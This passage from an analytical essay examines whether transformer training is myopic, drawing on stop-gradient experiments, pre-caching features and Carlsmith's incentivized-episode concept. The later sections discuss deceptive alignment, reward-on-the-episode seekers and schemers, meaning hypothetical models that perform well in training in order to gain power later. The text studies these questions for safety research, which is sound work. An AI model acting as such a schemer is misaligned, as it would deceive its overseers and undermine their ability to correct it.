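At $p=0.01$, the ordinary model computes a given sine even though there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use it. Preparation was evidently worthwhile on average during training, as the gradient derivation predicts. At $p=1$, the myopically trained model did no better than a model that always answers 0.

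Multiplication gave a less extreme result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models on ten million products of numbers with up to eight digits, written with the units digit first. The ordinary and myopic models were both almost perfect when the first number had at most three digits. When a four-digit number was multiplied by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got 99% of answers exactly right and the myopic model got 26%.

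Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. The zeros are easy to predict and carry no information, but an ordinary model could use those positions to work on the product. When the padding extended each number from five digits to ten, the ordinary model improved, reaching 99% on the longest products, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. They attribute the fall to attention having to find the relevant digits over a greater distance, with no useful work at the extra positions to make up for it.

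Rofin and colleagues separated the effects of attention and shared weights in their task of finding the tokens that most often followed "A". These are the average accuracies on the first answer token over ten training runs:

| | Shared weights | Untied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 99% | 100% |
| Myopic training | 76% | 76% |

Accuracy falls only when the gradient through attention is missing. With only three possible tokens, 76% is a poor score. Placing the stop-gradient later probably didn't cause the failure, because a stop-gradient in either place would remove the signal for marking the tokens after "A".

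Rofin and colleagues found that a myopic model of the board game Othello trained much less stably than an ordinary one and never reached the same performance. It also represented the board far less well. These results come from one run of each kind, with a six-layer model.

### Gaps of 0.12 and 0.76 on ordinary text

The tasks above establish that transformers can learn to prepare when a task demands it. Ordinary text may demand it less, since what helps to predict one word often helps with later ones. The two experiments on text had these designs:

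| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | Before the key and value multiplication | After it |
| Text | MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset | TinyStories, children's stories written by GPT-4 |
| Model | 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers | 4 layers, hidden states of 128 numbers |
| Sequence length | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Training | About 290 million tokens, once | About 16 million tokens, four times |
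| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

A gap of 0.12 means that the ordinary model gave the true next token about 13% more probability than the myopic model did, on geometric average. A gap of 0.76 means that the ordinary model gave it more than twice as much.

Wu and colleagues compare their gap with the baseline's loss of 5.33. Reading earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models get from earlier positions. The local myopic model's loss was 3.26, so the local bonus was 0.02, and the ordinary model seemed to give up very little accuracy on current tokens by preparing for later ones. The true bonus could be larger, since the new model had to use the frozen model's keys and values, and its training may not have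 found the best weights.

The two gaps come from experiments that differ in more than their text, so they don't show that children's stories need six times as much preparation as MS MARCO. Wu and colleagues found that the gap grows with model size in another set of models, but here the smaller model has the larger gap. One possible reason is the position of the stop-gradient. If $W_K$ and $W_V$ never learned from reading the past in Rofin and colleagues' models, then some of the 0.76 comes from reading the past badly, which isn't an effect of myopia under Wu and colleagues' definition. The amount of training could matter too, because a myopic model may learn more slowly. The units also differ somewhat, since loss per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Training the same model on the same text with each kind of stop-gradient would show how much the placement matters.

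The size of the TinyStories gap is not an accident of one run, because Rofin and colleagues trained several models of each kind from different random starts. The losses varied by about 0.10 for the ordinary models and 0.02 for the myopic ones. Wu and colleagues give only one figure for each of their GPT-2 models, so the local bonus of 0.02 is less certain than the gap of 0.12.

### What a measured gap says about ordinary training

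The myopia gap is defined as the difference between the best models of each kind, but an experiment can compare only the models that training found. In the earlier example where position 1 had room for two numbers, the defined gap was 0, yet myopic training could end with a loss of 4. A measured gap is therefore better evidence about what the cross-position gradient contributes to training than about how well a myopic model could do.

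If two training runs differ only in the stop-gradient, a clear gap in loss is good evidence that ordinary training uses later losses to improve earlier computation, and so is not myopic about computation. A small gap would be weaker evidence that ordinary training is myopic, because the myopic model might reach nearly the same loss by a different method, such as looking up the Eiffel Tower's city at position 5 instead of at "Tower". The gap would then measure only how much doing the work early lowers the loss, and an ordinary model might still do a lot of work early.

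We also can't tell from the gap whether preparation makes current predictions worse, because the gap could be large even if an ordinary model did all its preparing with capacity that the current prediction didn't need. The losses at different positions are more informative. Wu and colleagues tested their GPT-2 models on longer texts, where the ordinary model had an average loss of 4.67 and the myopic one 4.77. The myopic model had the lower loss at the beginning of the sequence, where there is little past to read and preparation has not yet helped. This suggests that the ordinary model sacrifices some accuracy there, as *How LLMs are and are not myopic* claimed, though the local bonus suggests that the sacrifice is small on average.

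None of these gaps is evidence about consequence-blindness. Every experiment used teacher forcing, so ordinary and myopic training are equally consequence-blind here. A stop-gradient between positions would therefore add no protection against the danger of training a model on the effects of its outputs.

### Does the cost grow with size?

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at eight sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap grew with model size. They take this as a sign that larger models do more pre-caching.

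The GPT-2 models started from random weights, but ten million sequences of 64 tokens were too few to train the larger Pythia models that way. Wu and colleagues therefore started both kinds of training for the Pythia models from the released checkpoints, which ordinary training had produced. The stop-gradient doesn't affect predictions, so the two copies of each Pythia model began with the same loss, and their losses differed only as the updates accumulated.

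This makes the sizes of the gaps hard to interpret. The myopic copy starts with features that ordinary training built for later positions, and it may keep many of them, which would make the measured gap too small. Myopic training removes such a feature only if the feature interferes with a current prediction or decays from disuse. But the myopic copy may also spend much of its short training recovering from the loss of features it relied on, which would make the gap too large. If either effect is stronger in larger models, it could produce part of the trend.

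A set of unpublished experiments suggests the same conclusion without this problem. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data. They tuned the training settings separately for each type, which matters because settings chosen for ordinary training could put myopic models at a disadvantage. The loss in performance from myopia was minimal in the smallest model and grew with size. The post gives no figures, describes the experiments as preliminary and cautions against treating them as strong evidence.

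The published comparisons on text all use sequences of 64 tokens, so they may understate how much cutting the gradient hurts performance in the long contexts that developers normally use. A model with a context of thousands of tokens has many more later predictions to prepare for, and in Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment the myopic model fell behind as the preceding text grew longer.

Wu and colleagues also measured the gradient in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, using checkpoints saved during its original training. The part that remains in myopic training was consistently larger than the cross-position part. They infer that the effect of each position's computation on its own prediction dominates training. That inference is reasonable, but the size of a gradient at one moment is an imperfect measure of its total effect, because a small gradient with a constant direction can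 move the weights further than a large one that keeps changing direction.

The increase in loss from stop-gradients does not always grow with model size. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes models with stop-gradients between blocks of layers rather than between positions, where each block learns from its own prediction loss. In one design with 125 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.046 with two blocks and by 0.132 with four. In a model with 400 million parameters, the increase with four blocks was 0.112. The lowest block reached almost the same loss as the whole stack, and the blocks above it added little because it had done little to prepare features for them. The paper calls this "representation myopia". It resembles the failure at earlier positions in myopic training, but it occurs across layers rather than positions.

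### What ordinary models prepare

Rofin and colleagues looked for differences between their TinyStories models that could explain the higher loss. They fitted linear probes for parts of speech and for grammatical relations such as subject and object. The probes worked about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. (Many words have the same part of speech wherever they occur, so even a model that read its context badly could represent it.)

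One feature did depend on later losses. Each training sequence was a 64-token excerpt, and the probes could estimate how far into the original story a token appeared. In the middle layers of the ordinary model, the gradient from later positions contributed more to this feature than the gradient from the current prediction. Position in the story is plausibly useful for predicting many later words.

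For a larger model they turned to Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Retraining it was too expensive, so they studied the finished model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into thousands of separate features. For each feature they found texts in which it was highly active, removed it at one position, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $d_{i+1}$ is the change in the prediction of the next token and $d_j$ the change for a later token $j$, the score is

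$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A feature with a high $Q$ mainly affects later predictions. Across 14,565 features, $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000, and features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. It makes sense for such features to help prepare for later predictions. For example, starting a class definition commits a programmer to a structure that affects many later lines, even if it hardly affects the next token.

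Rofin and colleagues then tested a common way of looking for planning in language models, which is to train a simple readout to predict a token several places ahead from the current hidden state and take its success as a sign of planning. If pre-caching were responsible, the readout should rely mostly on features with a high $Q$. At every distance they tried, up to five tokens, the correlation between a feature's $Q$ and the readout's reliance on it was negative, so the readout relied more on features that affect the next token. They regard this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs.

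The result weakens the case that a successful readout is evidence of pre-caching. It is less informative about how much pre-caching there is. A linear readout can find a feature that predicts a particular later word, but it may miss one that helps only in combination with text that hasn't appeared yet. An open bracket, for instance, affects many later predictions but does little to predict which token comes five places ahead. $Q$ also describes how the finished model uses a feature, which may differ from how the feature arose. Circuit sharing could have put a feature at a position where only later predictions use it.

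### Giving preparation its own hidden states

Larger experiments from 2026 keep the cross-position gradient and give the model separate places to prepare for later tokens and to predict the next one. If preparing and predicting interfere with each other in an ordinary transformer, separating them should lower the loss.

Monea and colleagues gave each token an input slot, which all later positions can attend to, and a prediction slot, which only nearby positions can attend to. The loss fell by 0.042 in the smallest model (53 million parameters) and by 0.068 in the largest (about 1.7 billion). But the extra slots also nearly doubled the computation, which could itself have lowered the loss. They therefore trained a control with the same extra slots, in which the prediction slot both predicted the next token and carried information to later positions.

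| Parameters | Gain of the control over an ordinary transformer | Gain from separate slots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 0.037 | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.048 | 0.068 | 0.020 |

Monea and colleagues emphasize that the total gain grows with model size. But the control's gain grows by almost exactly the same amount, so the growth seems to come from the extra computation. The part due to separation stays at about 0.02. The myopia gap could still grow with size, because larger models may benefit more from preparing for later tokens without that preparation interfering any more with their current predictions.

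*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) avoided the extra computation by splitting a 12-layer transformer into two six-layer stacks with separate weights. One stack stores information about the text, and the other reads it through attention and makes the predictions. The split model had a loss of 2.838, compared with 2.865 for the ordinary transformer. Letting every prediction layer read the final layer of the storage stack lowered the loss further, to 2.801. In an ordinary transformer, a position can read only the layer below, so the first improvement, 0.027, is a better estimate of the effect of separation alone. It is close to the 0.02 found by Monea and colleagues, and both are small compared with the improvement a transformer gets from reading earlier positions at all.

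Kim's separate stacks also make preparation easier to observe. A linear probe on the final storage layer predicted the next token with a loss of 4.8 to 5.4, about as badly as a bigram model (5.24), while the prediction stack reached 3.5 to 3.7. The storage stack, which did not have to predict the next token, kept a record of the previous token up to its last layer. The prediction stack used such records to find and continue phrases that had appeared before. When Kim disabled the three attention heads that contributed most to this record, the loss on tokens that repeated an earlier phrase rose by 0.095 to 0.202, compared with at most 0.020 for control heads.

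The ordinary transformer kept the same record through most of its layers and lost it abruptly in the last two. That fits the gradient path, since keeping information in the final layer does not reduce any later loss.

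## Whether the whole sequence counts as the episode

Ordinary training rewards a model for preparing for later tokens, so it seems to push the model to do well over a stretch longer than one token. The length of that stretch matters for deceptive alignment, which requires a model to have goals that extend beyond the current round of training. Researchers usually call the stretch an episode, but they use the word in two ways.

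### Two meanings of "episode"

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He needs a precise idea of "later", so he distinguishes two kinds of episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that trainers choose to call an episode and reward at the end. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action that training actively punishes the model for not optimizing. Training would not penalize a model for ignoring everything its action causes after that span.

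Carlsmith finds the incentivized episode by asking whether the gradients are causally sensitive to later consequences of the action, meaning that the consequences happen first and then affect the gradient. If a training run lasts from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can be at most six months long, because nothing after July 1 can affect an update. It may be much shorter. If trainers reward a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes, the incentivized episode is ten minutes, even if the model happens to learn a goal of collecting gold coins forever.

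The two kinds of episode can differ in length. Carlsmith describes an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If the trainers call each day an episode and use policy gradients, a simple reinforcement-learning method, the agent learns to take the point, so the incentivized episode is also one day. But in experiments that Carlsmith cites, another method, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, although it was supposed to ignore rewards on later days. Trainers therefore can't set the incentivized episode by choosing what to call an episode, and have to look at how the updates work to determine it.

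In another example, Carlsmith warns against treating each next-token prediction as an episode, which would be natural because each token has its own loss. Doing so could lead someone to conclude that training never directly pushes the model to think further ahead. Carlsmith's understanding of transformers, given without a derivation, is that training also rewards allocating computation to later tokens. Carlsmith doesn't say what the episode is instead, but the obvious candidate is the whole sequence.

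### The case for the whole sequence

The hidden state at "Tower" passes Carlsmith's test because gradient from the loss on "Paris" flows back to it. If the model could compute something at "Tower" that helped predict "Paris" but didn't, training would change the model.

Training also favours giving up accuracy at one position for a larger gain at another. In Carlsmith's example, an agent that gives up 1 point today for 10 tomorrow shows that the incentivized episode is longer than a day. The earlier example of a hidden state with room for one number has the same structure, since training leads to an error of 1 at position 1 in exchange for removing an error of 4 at position 2. If the agent's trade is evidence of a two-day episode, this trade should be evidence of a two-token episode. The summed loss gives every token equal weight, so the same reasoning applies to a token thousands of positions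 later.

A LessWrong commenter gave the real example of a model's record of the previous token, which helps later positions continue repeated phrases but is of little use for the current prediction. The commenter concluded that a model can do less than it could to predict the current token and spend more of its weights and computation on later ones. The record is good evidence that the model prepares for later tokens, but a model with spare capacity could keep the record without predicting the current token any worse.

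### The case against

An agent that gives away its point changes the situation that the next day's agent faces. Under teacher forcing, a language model's predictions can't change what comes later in the sequence, because the training text is fixed. Calling the sequence an episode may therefore suggest a kind of influence that the model doesn't have.

Another LessWrong commenter proposed making this precise by asking which free variables are causally upstream of the loss during training. A language model's hidden states affect later losses in the same window, while an output affects only its own loss. The commenter concluded that pretraining gives a model no direct incentive to fix habits that do harm only when it reads its own text, such as getting stuck repeating a phrase. If outputs affected later losses, training would penalize a prediction that started such a loop for all the bad predictions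 that followed.

A third commenter granted that gradients flowing to earlier positions break a narrow kind of myopia, but was not very concerned about it. The commenter argued that each prediction has its own loss, which keeps it calibrated, and that there are often few ways to change an early prediction to improve a later one without making the early one worse. Any change to the weights also has to help across many predictions before it can accumulate. The commenter therefore distinguished myopic perception, which language models lack, from myopic action, which they have, and considered only the second important.

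The first two of these reasons hold for outputs but not for hidden states, which can often store information for later without affecting the current prediction. The third reason does apply to hidden states, but it only rules out preparation that is rarely useful, and a record of the previous token is useful in almost every long text. When another reader made the point about half-hearted effort, the commenter agreed that a model can divide its computation between present and later tokens, even if its outputs should remain unbiased on average.

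Similarly, a student taking a written exam can spend less time on the first question to do better on the fifth, or make a note in the margin to use later. But the student's answer to the first question can't change what the fifth question is. It makes sense to say that the student is trying to do well on the whole exam, as long as we don't infer that the student is trying to influence the questions.

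One could also object that a pretraining sequence has no "later" at all. Carlsmith measures the incentivized episode in calendar time, and with teacher forcing the model processes all positions together, so the losses on "is" and "Paris" become available at practically the same moment. On this view, the model performs a single act, assigning a probability to the whole text, and the hidden state at "Tower" is just an intermediate step. Lower layers also compute things that higher layers use, and nobody considers that far-sighted.

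This objection is correct in that preparing for "Paris" need not involve any concern for the future. But if the model's act is to assign a probability to the whole text, training still scores that act on the whole text, not on one token. Calendar time is a poor measure of the episode here. Carlsmith notes that a model may track something like tokens or processing steps instead, and for pretraining, counting the episode in tokens is clearer.

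### Three possible acts

Carlsmith's definition refers to the consequences of a model's "actions" without specifying what counts as an action inside a language model. The two sides mostly disagree because they fill this gap differently:

| What counts as the act | Losses it affects | Episode that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The output at a position | The loss at that position | One token |
| A hidden state below the final layer | The loss at that position and at later positions that read it, directly or through others | The rest of the sequence, as far as gradients can return |
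| The weights | Every loss in the current batch of texts and, because the weights persist, losses in later batches | One update |

By Carlsmith's test, the episode in the last row ends with the update, not with the whole training run, because each update uses only the gradient of the current batch, which has no term for how the update will affect later batches. Today's update does affect the loss on tomorrow's texts, since it produces the weights that tomorrow's training starts from, but tomorrow's gradient won't reward it for having made those texts easier. A single update is also an odd sort of episode, since the texts in a batch have no order in time and the model doesn't choose its weights.

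The episode is the rest of the sequence if the goal is to predict what a model will compute, since the relevant act is then the hidden state. But a one-token episode, with the output as the act, is the right choice for predicting whether pretraining will teach the model to manipulate what comes next. Using the one-token definition for both purposes would miss computation that prepares for later tokens, while using the longer episode for both would suggest an incentive for manipulation that pretraining doesn't create.

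### The window and the document

If the hidden state is the act, the length of the episode depends on how developers split their training text. A model trains on windows of a fixed number of tokens, and no gradient in an ordinary transformer runs from one window to another. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, gives *Moby-Dick* as an example. The novel has about 285,000 tokens, so a window of 8,192 tokens, which Freeburg describes as the length most pretraining still uses, splits it into 35 fragments. Only about 3% of the possible pairs of an earlier and a later position then fall within the same fragment, and the opening chapter can receive no gradient from the ending.

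Developers may also scatter the fragments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection pretrained Beam, a model with about 501 billion parameters. The company cut long documents into pieces of up to 16,000 tokens and shuffled the pieces across the whole dataset, because a long document that filled several adjacent batches caused visible dips in the loss. It chose new cutting points each time it reused the data, so a sentence could fall at the end of a window on one pass, where the model had almost no later text to prepare for, and near the beginning of a window on another.

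The maximum episode length also changed during Beam's training. Pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens in windows of 16,000. The next stage used 850 billion tokens in windows of 32,000, and the third used 100 billion in windows of 512,000. About 96% of the tokens in these three stages therefore came in the shortest windows. The finished model's context length alone would hide this. The model can process half a million tokens, but it may have learned most of how to prepare for later tokens from much shorter texts.

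Most documents are shorter than a window, so developers usually pack several into each window to avoid wasting computation. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) describes several ways of choosing them: developers can draw at random from all their sources, draw from one source at a time, or search for documents similar to the one already in the window. Developers also decide whether to add an attention mask that stops tokens in one document from attending to tokens in the others.

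Suppose a window of 8,000 tokens contains a 3,000-token history of the Eiffel Tower followed by an unrelated 5,000-token tax guide. If a mask blocks attention between the two documents, only the last 100 positions of the history can attend to the hidden state at position 2,900, so the episode has at most 100 tokens left at that point. Without the mask, the 5,000 positions in the tax guide can attend to it too, and gradient from their losses can flow back to it. The window has about 32 million pairs of an earlier and a later position, and the mask removes 15 million of them (3,000 × 5,000).

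Without the mask, the gradient crosses the document boundary, so the incentivized episode runs past the end of the history and into the tax guide. If developers choose the second document at random, nothing specific to the Eiffel Tower will help to predict it on average, so the gradient from the tax guide does little to train the model to store the tower's city or height. It can still train the model to do something more general, such as producing hidden states that are easy to ignore when predicting an unrelated document.

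But if the second text is another article about the Eiffel Tower, retrieving the city while reading the first may well help the model predict the second. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers deliberately used such connections. They packed text in at least two languages into each sequence and allowed attention between the languages, which an ordinary mask would have blocked. The incentivized episode for that model therefore included text in another language.

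Experiments on masks suggest that unrelated neighbours usually have a small effect. In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), adding a mask to ordinary packing reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.64 to 9.53, which is a fall in loss of about 0.011 per token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) found that a mask had limited impact in standard pretraining but was important in continued training on very long sequences. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that masking helped with ordinary data, presumably because it removed distracting text, but that attention between related documents was generally beneficial.

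Neighbouring documents can also affect how quickly a model learns. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), models trained on packed documents needed more documents to converge. When the researchers disabled attention between documents, most of this difference disappeared.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the gradient, because a mask blocks both attention from the second document to the first and the gradient from the second document's loss to the computation on the first. To measure the effect of the longer episode alone, researchers would have to let tokens in the tax guide attend to the history but put a stop-gradient between the two documents.

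### Reading further than the gradient reaches

A mask limits how far both information and the gradient can travel, but some training methods limit only the gradient. Transformer-XL, an architecture from 2019, processes a long text in segments and caches the hidden states of the previous segment. Positions in the new segment can attend to these cached states, but the gradient stops there, so the new segment's losses can't change how the previous segment computed them.

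Suppose a document of 8,000 tokens is split into two segments of 4,000, and the cache holds the whole first segment. All 4,000 positions in the second segment can read the hidden state at position 3,990, but only the losses at the ten positions left in the first segment can adjust it. The losses at 3,990 later positions can adjust the hidden state at position 10. For both positions, the episode ends at the segment boundary by Carlsmith's test, but it would continue to the end of the document if we defined it by what later positions can read.

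Developers often train recurrent networks with a similar cut. If $m_t$ is the memory after token $x_t$, then

$$m_t=f(m_{t-1},x_t;\theta)$$

and the gradient of a loss at token 8,000 could in principle run back through all 8,000 applications of $f$. This takes a lot of computer memory, so developers use truncated backpropagation. They divide the text into chunks of, say, 200 tokens. At the end of each chunk they pass the value of $m_t$ on to the next but block the gradient. Information from the first token may survive to the end of the document, while no gradient runs back further than 199 tokens.

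The table compares these arrangements for the same 8,000 tokens. For each one, it counts the pairs of positions in which the earlier position can affect the later prediction, and the pairs in which the later loss can adjust the earlier computation.

| Arrangement | Pairs that information can connect | Pairs that the gradient can connect |
|---|---|---|
| One document, ordinary transformer | 32.0 million | 32.0 million |
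| Documents of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, no mask | 32.0 million | 32.0 million |
| Documents of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, mask | 17.0 million | 17.0 million |
| One document, two segments with a cache | 32.0 million | 16.0 million |
| One document, recurrent network, chunks of 200 tokens | 32.0 million | 0.8 million |
| One document, myopic training | 32.0 million | 0 |

Myopic training can be seen as the extreme case of segment caching, where each segment is one token long. In both cases, the model can read activations from earlier segments but had no incentive to make them useful for later ones. Truncation, which developers use to save resources, is a milder restriction that makes training myopic about anything beyond the chunk.

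However, the model may still prepare for tokens beyond the point where the gradient stops, because it uses the same weights at positions 10 and 3,990. If preparing for the next thousand tokens is useful at position 10, training will strengthen the computation that does this, and that computation will probably also run at position 3,990 unless the model can detect that the segment is about to end. Through this circuit sharing, the cache then contains information useful to the second segment, even though that segment's losses never trained the first segment to put it there.

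A similar thing can happen in recurrent networks. Suppose a name appears once and then not again for 500 tokens. If the network is trained on chunks of 200 tokens, no loss can directly train it to remember the name that long. But other names recur within a chunk, and learning to remember those may be enough to make the network remember this one too. We can therefore use the incentivized episode to identify which losses shaped the computation, but not to predict how far ahead the computation will be useful.

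### An objection to the incentivized episode

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's post of this part of *Scheming AIs* called the incentivized episode a confused concept. Carlsmith had described it as a span for which we know by definition that training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about anything beyond it. The commenter replied that no span shorter than the whole of training fits this description, because we can know by definition which events produce the gradient but not what the gradient will encourage. The commenter suggested the name "incentivizing episode" to avoid confusing the two.

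The commenter's main example assumes interpretability tools good enough for trainers to recognize whether a model cares about what happens after ten minutes. The trainers could then reward the internal patterns that constitute such caring, all within ten minutes. Nothing that happened later would affect the gradients, so by Carlsmith's test the episode would last ten minutes. Yet the trainers would have designed the process to produce concern for the longer term, and the commenter thought it misleading at best to say that the process didn't directly push the model toward that concern.

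The commenter also doubted that "directly" marks a real difference. Keeping a number $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, and it makes no difference which one we adjust. Likewise, an update changes the model's behaviour both within the episode and outside it. The effects outside are harder to predict, but they follow from the new weights just as directly. If models that do well within the episode are more likely to have a goal that reaches beyond it, then training exerts pressure towards that goal.

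The comment had received no reply there by September 2025, but the post anticipates part of it. Carlsmith accepts that a long-term goal can sometimes earn more reward within the episode than a short-term one. For example, a company might reward a model for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit, and a model that really aimed at long-term profit might score best. Carlsmith agrees that it is natural to say training directly pressures the model towards this goal, but still classifies the goal as extending beyond the episode, because the later profits themselves don't affect the gradient. Carlsmith likewise excludes cases where a supervisor rewards the model for consequences the supervisor has only predicted.

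Carlsmith gives two descriptions of the incentivized episode, and they can refer to different spans. The first is the span whose events can affect the gradient. The second is the span beyond which a model could ignore consequences without training penalizing it. In the interpretability example, the first span is ten minutes, but training would penalize a model that ignored everything after that. The objection is therefore convincing against any argument that measures the first span and infers the second from it by definition, but it doesn't show that the first span is ill-defined.

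Cached segments are a less contrived case. No loss in the second segment affects the computation in the first, so the first span ends at the boundary. But if a model can't tell where the boundary is, it can't stop preparing there without also stopping elsewhere, which training would penalize. The gradient within segments therefore indirectly supports preparation across them. Carlsmith's causal test is still useful for language models, because one can list exactly which losses send gradient to which hidden state, but it shouldn't be the only evidence about what training will produce.

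### Whether a pretrained model could seek reward on the episode

Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely to mean whatever signal trainers use to compute the gradient, and says that most of the discussion also applies to models that learn by next-token prediction. A reward-on-the-episode seeker is a model that understands how its training works and values performing well in it for its own sake. In Carlsmith's view, the structure of training doesn't settle whether training produces such a model.

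Preparing for later tokens does not by itself mean that a model seeks reward. A model that retrieves the city at "Tower" lowers the loss on a later token, but it can do this without representing the loss, knowing that it is in training or wanting anything. The stop-gradient experiments show that ordinary training produces such preparation, but they are not evidence that the resulting models seek reward.

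If a pretrained model did seek reward on the episode, its behaviour would depend on what it treated as the episode. A model that sought only to lower its loss on the next token would use all its computation at each position to predict that token. Where capacity is limited, training would favour a model that also prepared for later tokens, because it would reach a lower total loss. Doing well on the next token alone is therefore not the goal that best fits the training signal.

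A model that aimed to minimise loss over the whole sequence would divide its computation between the current prediction and later ones, as the summed loss favours. While the text is fixed, it would gain nothing by distorting any prediction. Its outputs could be identical to those of a model without that aim, so ordinary tests of prediction would not distinguish them. The two might behave differently once their outputs become part of the text they read, but pretraining does not directly favour either behaviour in that case.

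A model might instead want its loss to be low over the rest of its training, or forever. Carlsmith would not call this seeking reward on the episode, because the goal extends beyond the episode. If the model performed well in training in order to gain power to achieve that goal, Carlsmith would call it a schemer. Pretraining could conceivably produce such a goal by accident, or because it is simpler than one limited to the episode, as emphasized in the objection to Carlsmith's definition. But the cross-position gradient doesn't depend on how well the model achieves the goal after the window ends.

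If the whole sequence is the episode, the failure of myopia between tokens is less reason to worry about deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues say a deceptively aligned model needs an objective that extends across updates to its weights. Training on the sequence pushes a model to look ahead thousands of tokens rather than one, but every loss in the sequence contributes to the same update, so the episode ends before the weights change.

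## Training on sequences the model wrote itself

When a model trains on text it wrote itself, the words it predicts can become part of the input for later predictions. Teacher forcing prevents this. If the model samples "was" after "The Eiffel Tower", the rest of the text has to continue from "was". An early word can therefore make later words better or worse. Whether training rewards the model for choosing early words that improve later ones depends on how developers compute the update.

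### Stored text, fresh samples and end rewards

The simplest method is to save text that a model has written and train on it later by ordinary next-token prediction. In one example from *On-Policy Distillation*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, a model with 8 billion parameters learned from a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The stored text is fixed, so the gradient has the same form as for human text, and this would still be true if the smaller model had written the answers itself.

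Developers can also sample new text during the training run. Thinking Machines next had the smaller model, the student, generate its own solutions while a teacher model scored every token. A student trained only on the teacher's text isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. When it trains on fresh samples of its own, an error at position 10 is part of the context at position 50.

The third method is reinforcement learning with a reward at the end, such as 1 point for a correct final answer. By design, it reinforces early tokens according to what comes after them.

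### Two routes for a later reward

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_t$ the token that the model samples at position $t$, and $\pi_t$ the probability it gave that token. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward $J$ by following the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how good the outcome was after the model chose $y_t$. If it is positive, the update makes that token more likely in the same context. One standard choice is the return-to-go, $A_t=\sum_{k\ge t}r_k$, usually minus a baseline, where $r_k$ is the reward given at token $k$. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that earlier rewards can be left out because they are already fixed when the model samples $y_t$, so their contribution to the update averages to zero.

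When the only reward comes at the end, every token has the same return-to-go. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) points out that common methods such as GRPO give each token the final reward minus a baseline, regardless of what the token contributed.

To see how a later reward reaches an earlier position, give each position its own copy of the weights again. The probability $\pi_t$ depends on copies 1 to $t$, so its gradient is a sum over those copies. Collecting every term in which a later reward $r_k$ acts on copy $i$ gives

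$$r_k\Big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i+\sum_{t=i+1}^{k}\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_t\Big)$$

The term with $\pi_i$ is token credit, which changes the probability of choosing $y_i$ based on the reward that followed. The terms in the sum are cross-position gradient, which changes the probability of the tokens after $y_i$ by changing the hidden states that later positions attend to. The model samples no token at most prompt positions, so the reward gradient can reach their hidden states only through attention.

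Token credit has no counterpart in training on fixed text. The model samples different tokens, and training reinforces the ones that tend to precede high rewards. This works without any gradient flowing through the sampled tokens, which are discrete choices.

### Scoring each token only on its own reward

Developers can remove token credit for later rewards by setting $A_t=r_t$. This is the same as discounting future rewards by a factor of zero, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPD+*, note in their derivation. The reward $r_k$ then multiplies only the gradient of $\log\pi_k$, so its effect on an earlier copy $i$ shrinks to

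$$r_k\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_k$$

This remaining term is cross-position gradient. The reward at a later position $k$ can no longer make $y_i$ more likely because of what followed $y_i$, but it can still train the computation at position $i$ to be useful at position $k$. A stop-gradient between positions instead keeps $r_k\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i$ and removes the cross-position gradient.

For example, suppose a model samples two tokens, each "yes" or "no", and receives a reward of 1 at the second token if both are "yes". The hidden state at position 1 is a single number $h$. The probability of "yes" is $\sigma(h)$ at position 1 and $\sigma(2h)$ at position 2, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $h=0$ both probabilities are 50%, so the model earns the reward a quarter of the time. Raising $h$ increases the log-probability of "yes" at a rate of 0.5 at position 1 and 1 at position 2. The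 average gradient on $h$ is therefore $0.25\times0.5=0.125$ from token credit and $0.25\times1=0.25$ through attention:

| Rewards that count for a token | Ordinary attention | Stop-gradient between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Its own and all later ones | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Its own only | 0.25 | 0 |

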